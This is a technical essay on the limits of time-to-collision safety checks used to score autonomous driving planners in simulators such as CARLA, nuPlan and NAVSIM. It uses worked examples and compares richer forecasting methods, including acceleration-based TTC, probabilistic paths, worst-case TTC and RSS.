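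The table compares this threshold with the one-second check. The impact speeds apply if the ego vehicle brakes as soon as it fails the check.

| Closing speed | Gap at which the one-second check fails | Braking distance | Speed difference at impact | TTC threshold in the UN cut-in rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 5 m | 2.1 m | no impact | 0.77 s |
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 8.3 m | no impact | 1.18 s |
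| 15 m/s | 15 m | 18.8 m | 6.7 m/s | 1.60 s |
| 20 m/s | 20 m | 33.3 m | 12.6 m/s | 2.02 s |
| 25 m/s | 25 m | 52.1 m | 18.0 m/s | 2.43 s |

The two thresholds are equal at a closing speed of 7.8 metres per second. The fixed check is stricter than the UN formula below that speed and more lenient above it. Unlike the fixed check, the UN formula is meant to separate the cut-ins that a system must handle from those that may be impossible to avoid, so a planner that stays just above its threshold has no margin left.

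A threshold that depends on speed still fails to catch close following, because TTC is infinite when both cars drive at the same speed and so exceeds any threshold.

### Road users who are about to move

A pedestrian standing at the kerb has a speed of zero, so the forecast keeps them there. If the pedestrian is 1 metre outside the ego vehicle's path and the vehicle is 8 metres away, travelling at 10 metres per second, the vehicle passes the check. If the pedestrian then steps out at 1.4 metres per second, they enter the path after 0.7 seconds, just before the vehicle arrives.

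The check now fails, but the car needs 8.3 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. Even if it started braking immediately, it would hit the pedestrian at 2 metres per second. With the UN rule's 0.35-second delay, it would hit the pedestrian at 6.8 metres per second.

Pedestrians who are already walking may also change course. Nie and colleagues, cited in *Pedestrians' safety using projected time-to-collision to electric scooters*, reported four responses to an oncoming car: stepping back, rushing forward, walking diagonally and not reacting. Only a pedestrian who does not react is likely to match a constant-velocity forecast.

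A car that pulls out of a side road causes a similar delay. Suppose its front bumper is 1.5 metres from the ego vehicle's path, and the ego vehicle is 18 metres away at 15 metres per second. The other car accelerates at 2.5 metres per second squared and enters the path after 1.1 seconds. At first it moves so slowly that a constant-speed forecast predicts it will take more than a second to reach the path. The check flags the danger only after half a second, when the ego vehicle is 10.5 metres away and needs 18.8 metres to stop. Even if the ego vehicle brakes at once, it hits the other car at about 10 metres per second.

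An oncoming car waiting to turn across the ego vehicle's lane poses the same problem, because it is stationary until it starts to turn. A human driver might notice its indicator or its turned front wheels. CaRL could also use the indicator, because Jaeger and colleagues draw indicator lights into its input image. But the TTC check uses only position, heading and speed, so it doesn't penalise CaRL for failing to respond to the indicator.

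The forecast also misses a cut-in that has not begun. Two cars in neighbouring lanes typically have about 1.5 metres between their sides. If one drifts towards the other at 1 metre per second, the forecast shows a collision within a second only after half a second of drifting. The United Nations regulation, by contrast, requires "anticipatory behaviour" towards road users such as pedestrians and cars that cut in, so that the system reduces the risk before the situation becomes critical.

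Checks can also misjudge long lorries because of their shape. In *An improved 2D time-to-collision for articulated vehicles*, Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues (2025) used the CARLA simulator to model a lorry with a semitrailer cutting in ahead of a car. Their two-dimensional versions of time-to-collision could predict contact along the vehicles' sides, which the usual car-following formula could not. A test of overlapping boxes also detects side contact, but one rigid box for the whole lorry puts the trailer in the wrong place whenever the lorry bends at the joint.

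Treating every such possibility as a collision would be impractical, because a check that treated every pedestrian at the kerb as about to step out would fail most drives down a busy street. The constant-speed forecast avoids those false alarms by leaving out the possibility, even when there are clear signs of what the road user is about to do.

### Actors hidden from view

TTC is calculated for a pair of road users, so it cannot be calculated if either one is missing from the data. *Comparative assessment of safety indicators for vehicle trajectories on the highway* notes that surrogate measures cover only a predetermined set of situations that two interacting vehicles could be in before a crash.

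Suppose a van is parked beside the ego vehicle's lane, and a child could come out from behind it when the ego vehicle is 6 metres away. To stop within 6 metres after a 0.35-second delay, the ego vehicle must drive no faster than 6.6 metres per second (24 km/h). If no child appears, the ego vehicle passes the check at any speed. A planner that slows down for the van therefore makes less progress without improving its TTC score.

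The simulator determines whether the scorer has data on hidden actors. CARLA has the true position of every actor, so its data would include a child already running behind the van. A check could fail a camera-based planner for a danger its cameras couldn't detect. nuPlan's recordings contain only what the recording car detected, so they omit a child who stayed hidden throughout.

*Analysis of hazard perception characteristics based on driving behavior* found that drivers had a median TTC of 2.90 seconds in scenarios with covert hazards and 3.52 seconds in those with overt ones. A quarter of the values for covert hazards were below 1.64 seconds, so at least three-quarters of these conflicts would pass a one-second check.

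The United Nations regulation requires a system that detects nobody approaching in the next lane to assume, before a routine lane change, that a car is just beyond the range of its rear sensors. The system must assume that this car is travelling at 30 km/h above the speed limit, up to a maximum of 160 km/h.

If the ego vehicle drives at 100 km/h and the limit is 130, the imagined car travels at 160 km/h and closes at 16.7 metres per second. The regulation allows the lane change only if that car could stay at least 28 metres behind, the distance the ego vehicle covers in one second, without braking harder than 3 metres per second squared. If the car starts to brake 0.4 seconds after the lane change begins, the gap shrinks by 7 metres before it brakes and by another 46 while it brakes. The rear sensors therefore need a range of about 81 metres. A planner judged only by its TTC with the cars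 in the data could make the same lane change with a much shorter sensor range.

A planner's view can also be too small. Roach's input image covered 30 metres ahead of the car, 8 behind and 19 to each side. A crossing car at 22 metres per second covers those 19 metres in less than a second, so a one-second check could penalise a planner with this view for a car it couldn't yet see. Jaeger and colleagues found that small views caused many infractions involving fast cars, and they extended CaRL's view to 78 metres ahead, 50 behind and 64 to each side. In a comparison with 10 million training samples, the rate of vehicle collisions fell from 1.41 to 0.91. They attribute the improvement partly to the larger view and partly to a change that let the planner choose its own lane.

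### Making other drivers brake

Suppose the ego vehicle merges 5.5 metres ahead of a car that is closing at 5 metres per second. TTC is 1.1 seconds, so the ego vehicle passes the check at that moment. If the other driver takes one second to react, the gap shrinks to half a metre. To avoid a collision, that driver would then have to brake at

$$
\frac{5^2}{2 \times 0.5} = 25\ \text{m/s}^2,
$$

which is about three times what tyres can normally provide. With braking of 8 metres per second squared, the other car hits the ego vehicle with a speed difference of about 4 metres per second.

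When the ego vehicle changes lanes in front of another car, CaRL's check fails a moment later if neither vehicle changes speed, because it includes cars behind. nuPlan and NAVSIM exclude those cars, so their checks pass once the ego vehicle is fully in the new lane, however small the gap is.

Simulated reactive traffic can hide the danger. A follower that responds instantly has the full 5.5 metres to slow down and needs to brake at only 2.3 metres per second squared. The Intelligent Driver Model, which controls nuPlan's reactive cars, has no reaction delay, so the merge may look harmless.

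The United Nations regulation makes the merging vehicle responsible for leaving enough room. A routine lane change should avoid making an approaching car slow down. If the car does have to slow down, its deceleration must not exceed 3 metres per second squared. When the ego vehicle travels at 15 metres per second and has had a clear view of the approaching car, a closing speed of 5 metres per second requires a gap of about 21 metres, with 2 metres for the 0.4-second delay, 4 for braking and 15 for the required final distance. The gap in the example merge is about a quarter of that.

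### How bad the crash would be

TTC measures how soon a collision would happen but not how much harm it would do. Antonsson (2024), in *A General Measure of Collision Hazard in Traffic*, quotes Brown's observation that the minimum TTC in any collision is zero, whether the car "barely nudges" the other or hits it at 70 mph. Antonsson's company has applied for patents on a rival measure, but this criticism does not depend on that measure's merits. Antonsson also cites van der Horst's finding that severe conflicts have a low minimum TTC, but people do not regard every conflict with a low minimum TTC as severe.

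A common way to estimate severity is delta-v, the sudden change in a vehicle's velocity during a crash. For an ego vehicle of mass $m_E$ and another vehicle of mass $m_A$, with velocities $\mathbf{v}_E$ and $\mathbf{v}_A$, the formula that Wang and colleagues give is equivalent to

$$
\Delta v_E = \frac{m_A}{m_E + m_A}\,|\mathbf{v}_E - \mathbf{v}_A|.
$$

Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 15 metres per second, 0.9 metres behind a car of equal mass travelling at 14 metres per second. TTC is 0.9 seconds, and a collision at those speeds would change the ego vehicle's velocity (delta-v) by 0.5 metres per second. Now suppose the car is instead 27 metres away and approaching head-on, with both vehicles travelling at 15 metres per second. TTC is again 0.9 seconds, but delta-v is 15 metres per second. If the oncoming vehicle is a lorry with ten times the ego vehicle's mass, delta-v is about 27 metres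 per second.

All three situations fail the check and receive the same penalty. If the lorry were 33 metres away, TTC would be 1.1 seconds and the ego vehicle would pass the check, while the car about to nudge another one would still fail. CaRL's separate collision penalty doesn't correct this, because it is the same for every collision.

### Three of CaRL's crashes

Jaeger and colleagues publish several of CaRL's failures, three of which resemble the missed dangers above. They report no experiment that removes only the TTC penalty, so there is no evidence that the penalty's limits caused these crashes.

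The first is the CARLA crash mentioned earlier, in which a non-reactive car ran a red light and hit CaRL's car from behind. CaRL accelerated to get out of the way, but too slowly. CARLA counts such collisions against the ego vehicle.

The published example gives no speeds, but a one-second warning would probably be of little use. If the ego vehicle drives at 5 metres per second and the other car approaches from behind at 20, the check first fails when they are 15 metres apart. To escape by accelerating alone, the ego vehicle would have to accelerate at 7.5 metres per second squared, which is more than an ordinary car can manage. It would have to detect earlier that the other car was not slowing for the light.

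In nuPlan, CaRL hit non-reactive pedestrians and left the road while trying to avoid them. It did much better with pedestrians in CARLA, where its collision rate was 0.01 for pedestrians and 0.36 for vehicles. CARLA's pedestrians are easier to forecast, which may explain the difference, but the simulators also differ in many other ways.

The third crash happened during an unprotected turn, a turn across traffic that no signal holds back. A non-reactive vehicle hit the side of CaRL's car near the rear. Such turns often take longer than the check's horizon.

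Suppose the ego vehicle is moving at 5 metres per second and its front is 3 metres from the path of an oncoming car. The path is 2 metres wide and the ego vehicle is 4.5 metres long, so the ego vehicle must travel 9.5 metres to get clear, which takes 1.9 seconds. The oncoming car will arrive in 1.6 seconds and hit the last 1.5 metres of the ego vehicle's side. A one-second forecast made at the start contains no collision, so the check passes. It fails 0.6 seconds later, when the front of the ego vehicle has reached the other car's path. By then the ego vehicle can't stop short of the path, and must immediately accelerate at 3 metres per second squared to clear it in time.

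On a real road, the oncoming driver might brake. Jaeger and colleagues attribute CaRL's collisions in nuPlan partly to recorded actors that cannot react and partly to reactive actors that behave abruptly.

### How common false alarms could be

Jaeger and colleagues replayed human drivers' exact paths among recorded traffic, and about 36 of 1,118 simulations (3.2 per cent) failed nuPlan's TTC check. Some of these failures were probably real close calls, so 3.2 per cent is a rough upper limit on the false alarm rate for these drives.

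That is a small share of all drives but could be a large share of the failures. PDM-Closed failed in 6.7 per cent of the same simulations, so if it had as many false alarms as the human drivers could have had, they would make up nearly half of its failures.

A threshold that rises with speed can also flag many harmless encounters. Wang and colleagues applied theirs to recordings of 110,500 vehicles on German motorways, which left 111 encounters. For each, they calculated the smallest acceleration that would have avoided a collision by braking, steering or both. After they discarded cases caused by faulty data, only 7 needed more than 3.4 metres per second squared, a limit that earlier studies use for high risk. The others may still have been uncomfortable, but a moderate manoeuvre would have avoided a collision.

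### Bends and turning vehicles

nuPlan's straight-line forecast causes false alarms on ordinary bends as well as at junctions. Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 12 metres per second round a bend with a radius of 50 metres, and a line of stationary cars occupies the lane on the outside. There are 1.5 metres between the ego vehicle's side and theirs. In one second, the straight-line forecast moves the ego vehicle's front corner about 1.9 metres outwards, into the line of cars. The check fails, although the ego vehicle is following its lane.

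Other turning vehicles cause the same error. In a country that drives on the right, suppose a car comes out of a side road on the ego vehicle's left and turns right into the oncoming lane. Halfway through the turn, it points diagonally at the ego vehicle's lane. At 5 metres per second and an angle of 45 degrees, a straight-line forecast moves it 3.5 metres sideways in one second. If it keeps turning with a radius of 8 metres, it moves only 2.2 metres sideways in that time and ends up almost parallel to the road. The extra 1.3 metres in the forecast can be enough to predict a collision that would not happen.

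Behera and colleagues consider a constant heading reasonable for gradual lane changes on motorways but inadequate for short lane changes, intersections and roundabouts. *Second-Order Time to Collision With Non-Static Acceleration* (Nick Zinat Matin, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) also finds that the constant-velocity assumption fails at turns and roundabouts. They instead assume a fixed steering-wheel angle, which matches the bicycle model.

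A bicycle-model forecast with the current steering angle removes both false alarms above, because both vehicles are steering steadily. It can cause new ones when the steering is about to change. A car just leaving a 20-metre-radius bend at 10 metres per second will soon straighten its wheels, but the forecast keeps it turning and puts it 2.4 metres to the side after one second, possibly in the next lane. With zero steering, the bicycle model produces the same false alarms as the constant-velocity forecast.

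### Planned braking and lane changes

The gentle stop behind a queue described earlier passed a one-second check, but a firmer stop can fail it, because the forecast ignores the braking. If a car brakes steadily at $b$ and stops with a gap of $m$ metres, its TTC at speed $v$ and the lowest value that it reaches are

$$
\mathrm{TTC} = \frac{v}{2b} + \frac{m}{v}, \qquad \mathrm{TTC}_{\min} = \sqrt{\frac{2m}{b}}.
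$$

The time to collision is lowest at a speed of $\sqrt{2bm}$, where it falls below one second if $b$ is greater than $2m$. A car that stops 1 metre behind the queue therefore fails a one-second check if it brakes harder than 2 metres per second squared. With a gap of 2 metres, the limit is 4 metres per second squared.

If a car brakes at 4 metres per second squared and stops with a gap of 1 metre, its lowest TTC is 0.7 seconds. It fails the check while slowing from 6.8 to 1.2 metres per second, which takes 1.4 seconds. nuPlan's comfort limit for braking is 4.05 metres per second squared, so this stop can count as comfortable and still fail the TTC check.

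The bicycle model does not help here, because the car is driving straight and the forecast still keeps its speed constant. The forecast would have to include the braking.

Some of these failures are arguably not false alarms. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that brakes at 4 metres per second squared stops in 12.5 metres. If its brakes are 10 per cent weaker than expected, it needs 13.9 metres and hits the queue. Although the check doesn't take the planned braking into account, the failure correctly indicates that the plan leaves little room for error.

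A lane change can produce an even lower TTC without much danger. Wang and colleagues describe a vehicle that moved out from behind a truck on a motorway. Its TTC along the road fell to 0.09 seconds and its headway to 0.05 seconds. But it was already moving sideways into a free lane, and it needed an acceleration of at most 0.82 metres per second squared to avoid a collision. Their TTC calculation left out sideways movement. A check with boxes that follow the car's direction of travel includes it and might pass such a manoeuvre.

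### Noisy measurements

An error in a vehicle's measured heading causes a growing error in its forecast position. At 15 metres per second, a heading error of 3 degrees moves the forecast 0.8 metres to the side after one second. An error of 6 degrees moves it 1.6 metres, enough to place the forecast position of a car in the next lane in the ego vehicle's path.

Speed errors affect TTC directly. If the ego vehicle is 5 metres behind another car and is closing at 4 metres per second, TTC is 1.25 seconds. If the software overestimates the closing speed by 1 metre per second, it calculates a TTC of 1 second.

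Even precise position data can give inaccurate speeds. The motorway recordings that Wang and colleagues used have a typical position error of less than 10 centimetres. If two unsmoothed positions a tenth of a second apart are each wrong by 10 centimetres in opposite directions, the speed calculated from them is wrong by 2 metres per second. Smoothing reduces this error but makes the calculated speed respond later to real braking.

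One bad measurement can cause a whole drive to fail in nuPlan. If each of the 150 or so checks in a drive had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing by mistake, 14 per cent of drives would fail. Real errors usually last for several checks in a row, so fewer drives would fail at the same error rate.

The bicycle model does not remove these errors and can make them worse, because noise in the heading also distorts the estimated steering angle. CARLA largely avoids the problem because the simulator provides each vehicle's exact position and speed. In nuPlan and NAVSIM, which rely on recordings of real traffic, measurement errors can affect the score and hide a real danger, for example when the software underestimates the closing speed.

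## Replacing the constant-speed forecast with richer prediction

The constant-speed forecast misses many dangers because it gives each road user a single future in which nothing changes. Researchers have built richer forecasts that add acceleration, allow several possible paths, assume worst-case behavior, or model how drivers respond to one another. These forecasts catch different dangers, and most of them produce false alarms of their own.

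The same scene shows how they differ. The ego vehicle drives at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a junction where it has priority. An oncoming car is stopped in the junction, waiting to turn across the ego vehicle's lane. Its front bumper is 1 metre from the strip of road the ego vehicle will drive over. The ego vehicle is 30 metres, or 2 seconds, from the other car's path. For simplicity, the paths cross at right angles, and both cars are 4.5 metres long and 2 metres wide.

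Suppose the waiting driver now pulls out, accelerating at 2 metres per second squared. The turning car enters the ego vehicle's path after 1 second and needs 2.7 seconds to clear it, so the ego vehicle will hit its side. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, the ego vehicle needs 18.8 metres to stop, so it has to start braking within 0.75 seconds.

A one-second constant-speed check passes while the other car is waiting. It first fails one second after the turn begins, when the ego vehicle is 15 metres away. If the ego vehicle brakes only then, it hits the turning car at 6.7 metres per second.

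### Adding acceleration

Modified TTC assumes that each vehicle keeps its present acceleration as well as its direction. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI2-Active Safety*, describe it as a measure for conflicts between a car and the one ahead. Write $\Delta v = v_F - v_L$ for the closing speed and $\Delta a = a_F - a_L$ for the follower's acceleration minus the leader's. The cars touch when the follower has gained the whole gap $d$:

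$$
d = \Delta v\,t + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta a\,t^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathrm{MTTC} = \frac{-\Delta v + \sqrt{\Delta v^2 + 2\,\Delta a\,d}}{\Delta a}.
$$

If $\Delta a$ is zero, the first equation gives ordinary TTC. If the expression under the root is negative, the cars never touch in the forecast.

This removes the false alarm that a firm but planned stop behind a queue can cause. A car that brakes steadily at $b$ and will stop $m$ metres short of the queue has $\Delta v^2 = 2b(d-m)$ and $\Delta a = -b$. The expression under the root is then $2b(d-m) - 2bd = -2bm$, which is negative for any positive $m$, so the car passes the check however hard it brakes. It would pass even if it were going to stop 10 centimetres from the queue, so the check no longer flags a plan that leaves little room for error.

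Potential TTC is a special case in which the leader brakes steadily and the follower keeps its speed. With the leader braking at $b$, the formula becomes

$$
\mathrm{PTTC} = \frac{-\Delta v + \sqrt{\Delta v^2 + 2bd}}{b}.
$$

In the earlier example, two cars drive 5 metres apart at 15 metres per second until the leader brakes at 8 metres per second squared. Ordinary TTC falls below one second only after half a second, which is too late. Potential TTC is 1.12 seconds as soon as the leader brakes and falls below one second after 0.12 seconds. If the follower brakes equally hard at that point, the cars stop 3.2 metres apart. Before the leader brakes, both measures are infinite.

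*PTTC (Potential Time To Collision)*, from the same online catalogue as the TTC entry, rates the measure's sensitivity as high for car following but its specificity as low. The follower usually reacts, so many of the forecast collisions would never happen.

In the turning scene, adding acceleration to the forecast makes no difference while the other car waits, because its speed and acceleration are both zero. Once the car pulls out, the forecast correctly shows a collision 2 seconds ahead, but a one-second check still fails only when the ego vehicle is one second away. With a two-second threshold, the check fails almost at once, and the ego vehicle has room to stop. With a constant-speed forecast and the same threshold, the check fails about a quarter of a second later, at 26.5 metres, which is also early enough. Nearly all the benefit in this scene therefore comes from looking two seconds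 ahead instead of one.

Including acceleration in the forecast helps more when the other car takes longer to reach the ego vehicle's path. In the earlier example of a car pulling out of a side road 18 metres ahead, the constant-speed check fails after half a second, and the ego vehicle hits the car at about 10 metres per second. With acceleration included, the check fails after 0.2 seconds, and the impact speed drops to 6.7 metres per second.

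Acceleration is also harder to measure than speed. If a program estimates it from three unsmoothed positions a tenth of a second apart, each wrong by up to 10 centimetres, the estimate can be wrong by 40 metres per second squared, several times what any car can do. Acceleration also rarely lasts long. If a forecast keeps the turning car accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, the predicted car leaves the junction normally after 3 seconds but is travelling at 58 km/h after 8.

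### Several possible paths

A driver who is waiting to turn may go or stay, and no single path can represent both. A probabilistic forecast lists several possible futures and gives each a probability $p_k$. The program calculates a separate TTC for each future, and the probability of a collision course within $T$ seconds is the total probability of the futures whose TTC is at most $T$:

$$
P(T) = \sum_{k\,:\,\mathrm{TTC}_k \le T} p_k.
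$$

Some researchers instead report the expected TTC, which is the average over the futures that contain a collision, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose the forecast gives the waiting car a 10 per cent chance of pulling out now and a 90 per cent chance of staying. Then $P(2\text{ s})$ is 0.1 before the car has moved, so a planner could lose marks for failing to slow down. The expected TTC is 2 seconds, and would be the same if the chance of pulling out were 1 or 90 per cent. A score must therefore include the probability as well, and somebody has to decide whether 10 per cent is enough to fail the check.

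Mohamed and Saunier (2013), in *The Influence of Motion Prediction Methods on Surrogate Safety Measures*, compared four ways of generating the paths:

- Constant velocity gives one straight path from the vehicle's centre.
- Normal adaptation gives 100 paths, each with small random changes of speed and direction at every step. The accelerations range up to 2 metres per second squared either way, and small ones are the most likely.
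- A set of initial positions gives several straight paths, one from each point that the video software tracked on the vehicle. The points roughly represent its size.
- Motion patterns give paths that other road users have taken at the same place, replayed at the vehicle's present speed.

They applied these methods to video recordings of 82 collisions and 213 conflicts, and counted a predicted collision when two forecast positions came within 1.8 metres. Constant velocity from the centre produced the fewest TTC values, and the last two methods usually produced the most. The table gives the share of events whose smallest TTC was below one second, calculated from their results.

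| | Collisions below 1 s | Collisions with no TTC | Conflicts below 1 s | Conflicts with no TTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set of initial positions | 97% | 2% | 50% | 3% |
| Motion patterns | 85% | 7% | 46% | 14% |

The straight-line forecast from several points detected more of the collisions than the patterns, possibly because drivers who crash are often not following an ordinary path. The figures do not measure how early each method gave a warning, because TTC should reach zero in any collision. But they suggest that much of the trouble with constant velocity at junctions comes from treating vehicles as points, which the bounding boxes in CaRL, nuPlan and NAVSIM already avoid. Westhofen and colleagues also suggest using sets of points or searching several trajectories for a collision as remedies.

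A neural network can supply the paths instead. In *Trajectory Prediction for Vehicle Conflict Identification at Intersections*, Abdelraouf, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict vehicles' positions and headings, drew a rotated box around each prediction and calculated TTC for every pair of vehicles. Wu and colleagues use a network that considers groups of vehicles together, such as three cars changing lanes in turn, and predicts several possible paths for each surrounding vehicle, with probabilities. They combine these paths with the ego vehicle's simulated motion to get a distribution of TTC values rather than a single one. In tests on motorway recordings, they report earlier warnings than other versions of TTC gave.

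### St-Aubin's comparison of three forecasts

The choice of forecast can change which places look dangerous. In *Comparison of Various Time-to-Collision Prediction and Aggregation Methods for Surrogate Safety Analysis*, a paper presented at a transport research conference, St-Aubin, Saunier and Miranda-Moreno (2015) compared three forecasting methods (constant velocity, normal adaptation and motion patterns). *Driver Behaviour and Road Safety Analysis Using Computer Vision* (St-Aubin, 2016) reports the comparison more fully, with data on 196,808 road users in 35 merging zones at roundabouts in Québec. A merging zone is the part of a roundabout where one entry road joins the ring. Cameras filmed each site for about a day, and software extracted the path of every road user.

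The motion-pattern forecast works like a large table of past traffic. It divides the site into squares of 1 metre by 1 metre and sorts the recorded road users by speed, lane and distance along the lane. To forecast a car that is travelling at 52 km/h, it looks up the cars that passed the same stretch of the same lane at between 50 and 55. The share of them that were in a given square $t$ seconds later becomes the probability $P_A(x,y,t)$ that car $A$ will be there. The probability that cars $A$ and $B$ meet in that square is

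$$
P_{AB}(x,y,t) = P_A(x,y,t)\,P_B(x,y,t),
$$

and the TTC for that meeting is $t$.

St-Aubin then ranked the 35 sites by how many encounters per hour had a TTC below 1.5 seconds, and measured how well the rankings from different forecasts agreed. A rank correlation of 1 means two forecasts put the sites in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The figures below use the 15th percentile of each encounter's TTC values.

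| Forecasts compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Constant velocity and normal adaptation | 0.99 |
| Constant velocity and motion patterns | 0.71 |
| Normal adaptation and motion patterns | 0.69 |

Small random variations around a straight path made almost no difference to the ranking, because variations to the left and right mostly cancel out. Paths that followed the road changed the ranking considerably, because a straight path soon leaves the curved lane of a roundabout.

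Constant velocity and normal adaptation also produced many TTC values close to zero. St-Aubin considered these suspicious because the data contained only one real collision among 176,749 pairs of road users. The near-zero values are evidence of false alarms, but they do not establish that the motion-pattern ranking was better. There were not yet enough crash records from the same sites to test which ranking better matched them.

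St-Aubin and colleagues recommend predicting movement with motion patterns. They also recommend summarizing an encounter by the 15th percentile of its TTC values rather than the minimum, which nuPlan uses, because a single tracking error can produce a very low minimum. In a 5-second encounter with ten TTC values per second, the 15th percentile ignores about the lowest seven. That removes most isolated errors, but it can also hide a real close call that lasts half a second.

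Motion patterns need a lot of data from each site. In one table, 80 per cent of the combinations of speed, lane and position accounted for only 20 per cent of the recorded trajectories. Unusual behaviour, which is often the most dangerous, therefore had the least data. The forecast also covered only about 5 seconds, because cars then left the filmed area.

Multiplying the probabilities adds another error, because it treats the two drivers as independent. If each car has a 30 per cent chance of being in a particular square at a particular moment, the formula gives a 9 per cent chance that both will be there. But one driver usually sees the other and gives way, so the true chance is much lower.

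### A planner that learned to predict TTC

RaSc, a 2024 planner, learned from human TTC values during training. In *Risk-Aware Self-Consistent Imitation Learning for Trajectory Planning in Autonomous Driving*, Fan, Li and Wang started from a network that copies human driving and predicts other road users' paths. They argued that copying a path does not teach a network why the driver chose it. A plan can be within centimetres of the human's path and still scrape a parked car.

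They therefore added a part that predicts the TTC between pairs of road users one second in the future. It estimates whether that TTC will be below 10 seconds and, if so, its value. The training has three goals:

- the planned path should match the human's
- the predicted TTCs should match those in the recording
- the predicted TTCs should match those calculated from the network's own planned and predicted paths.

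Late in training, the program also focuses on examples where the network's outputs contradict each other, including plans that look close to the human's but lead to a different TTC.

The table shows the results on a standard set of nuPlan simulations with non-reactive traffic.

| Version | Closed-loop score | Avoiding at-fault collisions | TTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying paths only | 79 | 87 | 82 |
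| With human TTCs | 83 | 93 | 88 |
| With human TTCs and self-consistency | 85 | 95 | 89 |
| With selected hard examples as well | 86 | 97 | 92 |

Collision results improved along with TTC, so the network did not merely learn to satisfy the TTC measure. In reactive traffic, however, RaSc scored 75, while an earlier learned planner and the simple Intelligent Driver Model planner both scored 77. Fan and colleagues attribute the lower score to RaSc's reliance on predicting other road users, because the simulated cars behaved differently from the recorded ones.

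RaSc's network predicts where everybody will be in one second, but the TTC from that moment still assumes constant speed and heading. RaSc's scores are now mainly of historical interest, since CaRL reached 91 to 94 on nuPlan a year later without copying human drivers.

### Assuming the worst

A cautious evaluator can drop probabilities and ask how soon a collision could happen if both road users moved in the worst way. *Worst Time To Collision (WTTC)*, another entry in the catalogue, defines this as the smallest TTC over every pair of possible paths:

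$$
\mathrm{WTTC} = \min_{p_1 \in \mathrm{Tr}_1,\; p_2 \in \mathrm{Tr}_2} \mathrm{TTC}(p_1, p_2),
$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}_1$ and $\mathrm{Tr}_2$ contain all the paths that the chosen motion model allows each road user.

Reachable sets make this practical to compute. A reachable set contains every position that a road user could occupy after $t$ seconds. In a simple model, a road user can accelerate at up to $a$ in any direction. The reachable set of its centre is then a disc around the constant-velocity forecast, with radius

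$$
r(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,t^2.
$$

If $a$ is 8 metres per second squared, the radius is 4 metres after one second and 36 metres after three. The program enlarges the discs to allow for the vehicles' size, and the worst TTC is the first moment when the enlarged discs touch. Real cars cannot move sideways from a standstill, so the disc is larger than the set of positions a car can actually reach. Researchers accept this because an oversized disc never misses a collision that the acceleration limits allow.

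In the turning scene, this check flags the danger while the other car is still waiting. If that car could pull out at 4 metres per second squared, it would enter the ego vehicle's path after 0.7 seconds. The ego vehicle therefore fails a one-second check whenever it comes within a second of the crossing, whether or not the other driver moves. Slowing down does not help, because even a slower car must come within a second of the crossing before reaching it. The ego vehicle could pass the check only by waiting until the other car had gone.

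Ordinary traffic in neighbouring lanes also fails the check. If two cars are 1.5 metres apart and each can accelerate sideways at 4 metres per second squared, they could touch after 0.6 seconds. The catalogue therefore rates the measure's sensitivity as almost maximal and its specificity as low. It recommends worst TTC for filtering recordings, where a false alarm only means that someone takes a second look at a harmless scene. In a planner's reward, the same false alarms would make the planner stop in traffic.

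Mohamed and Saunier tested a less extreme measure, the probability of unsuccessful evasive action. The program gives each road user 100 random combinations of steering and braking or accelerating, then calculates the share of combined paths that still end in a collision. This distinguishes encounters that have the same TTC but different room to escape. The probability peaked above 0.8 in 41 per cent of the recorded collisions but only 3 per cent of the conflicts. But it stayed below 0.2 in 17 per cent of the collisions, so most of the sampled manoeuvres would have avoided those collisions.

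Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the company Mobileye proposed in 2017, limits the worst case to behaviour that a driver should reasonably expect. For car following, it assumes that the leader may brake as hard as $b_{\max}$. The follower may accelerate at $a$ during a reaction time $\rho$, and then brakes at no less than $b_{\min}$. The minimum safe gap is the difference between their stopping distances, or zero if that is negative:

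$$
d_{\min} = v_F\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_F + a\rho)^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_L^2}{2\,b_{\max}}.
$$

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking of 4 for the follower and 8 for the leader, the safe gap is 25.7 metres when both cars travel at 15 metres per second. A car following at 5 metres fails before either car brakes, although its TTC is infinite. The formula also has no fixed horizon. At 20 metres per second, it requires a gap of 65 metres to a stationary queue, so the trajectory that passes NAVSIM's check 25 metres from a queue fails under this formula.

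These results depend heavily on the chosen values, so two evaluators can both apply RSS and disagree about ordinary driving. With the values above, a car that follows at 15 metres per second with a headway of 1.5 seconds also fails. If the follower can brake at 6 metres per second squared instead of 4, the safe gap falls to 15 metres and the same car passes easily.

RSS handles the turning scene with its right-of-way rules. The ego vehicle has priority, so it may expect the waiting car to give way until it becomes clear that the car will not. This avoids failing every vehicle that drives past a waiting car. But RSS, like the constant-speed check, does not flag the ego vehicle's speed as unsafe before the other car moves. Once the car pulls out, RSS requires the ego vehicle to avoid the crash if it can, even though the other driver is at fault.

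### Modelling how others respond

In all the forecasts so far, the predicted motion of other road users does not depend on what the ego vehicle is about to do. But drivers watch each other, and the waiting driver decides whether to turn based on how far away the ego vehicle is and whether it seems to be slowing. An interaction-aware forecast predicts the others' motion separately for each plan the ego vehicle might follow.

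Mertens, Ruof and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections*, split this problem into two steps. A small neural network first predicts whether a driver who must give way will enter the junction ahead of a car with priority. Its inputs are each car's speed and distance from the relevant point at the junction. A second network then predicts each car's acceleration based on that predicted decision. The program repeats both steps to forecast 10 seconds of traffic.

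Older models use a fixed critical gap. Mertens and colleagues explain that a driver at a stop sign is likely to cross if the next car is more than about 6 seconds away, and to merge if it is more than about 4. In the turning scene, the ego vehicle is 2 seconds away, so such a model predicts that the other driver will wait. If the ego vehicle slowed to 5 metres per second, it would be 6 seconds away, and the model might predict that the driver would go. A planner can use these predictions to tell when slowing down will encourage another driver to turn.

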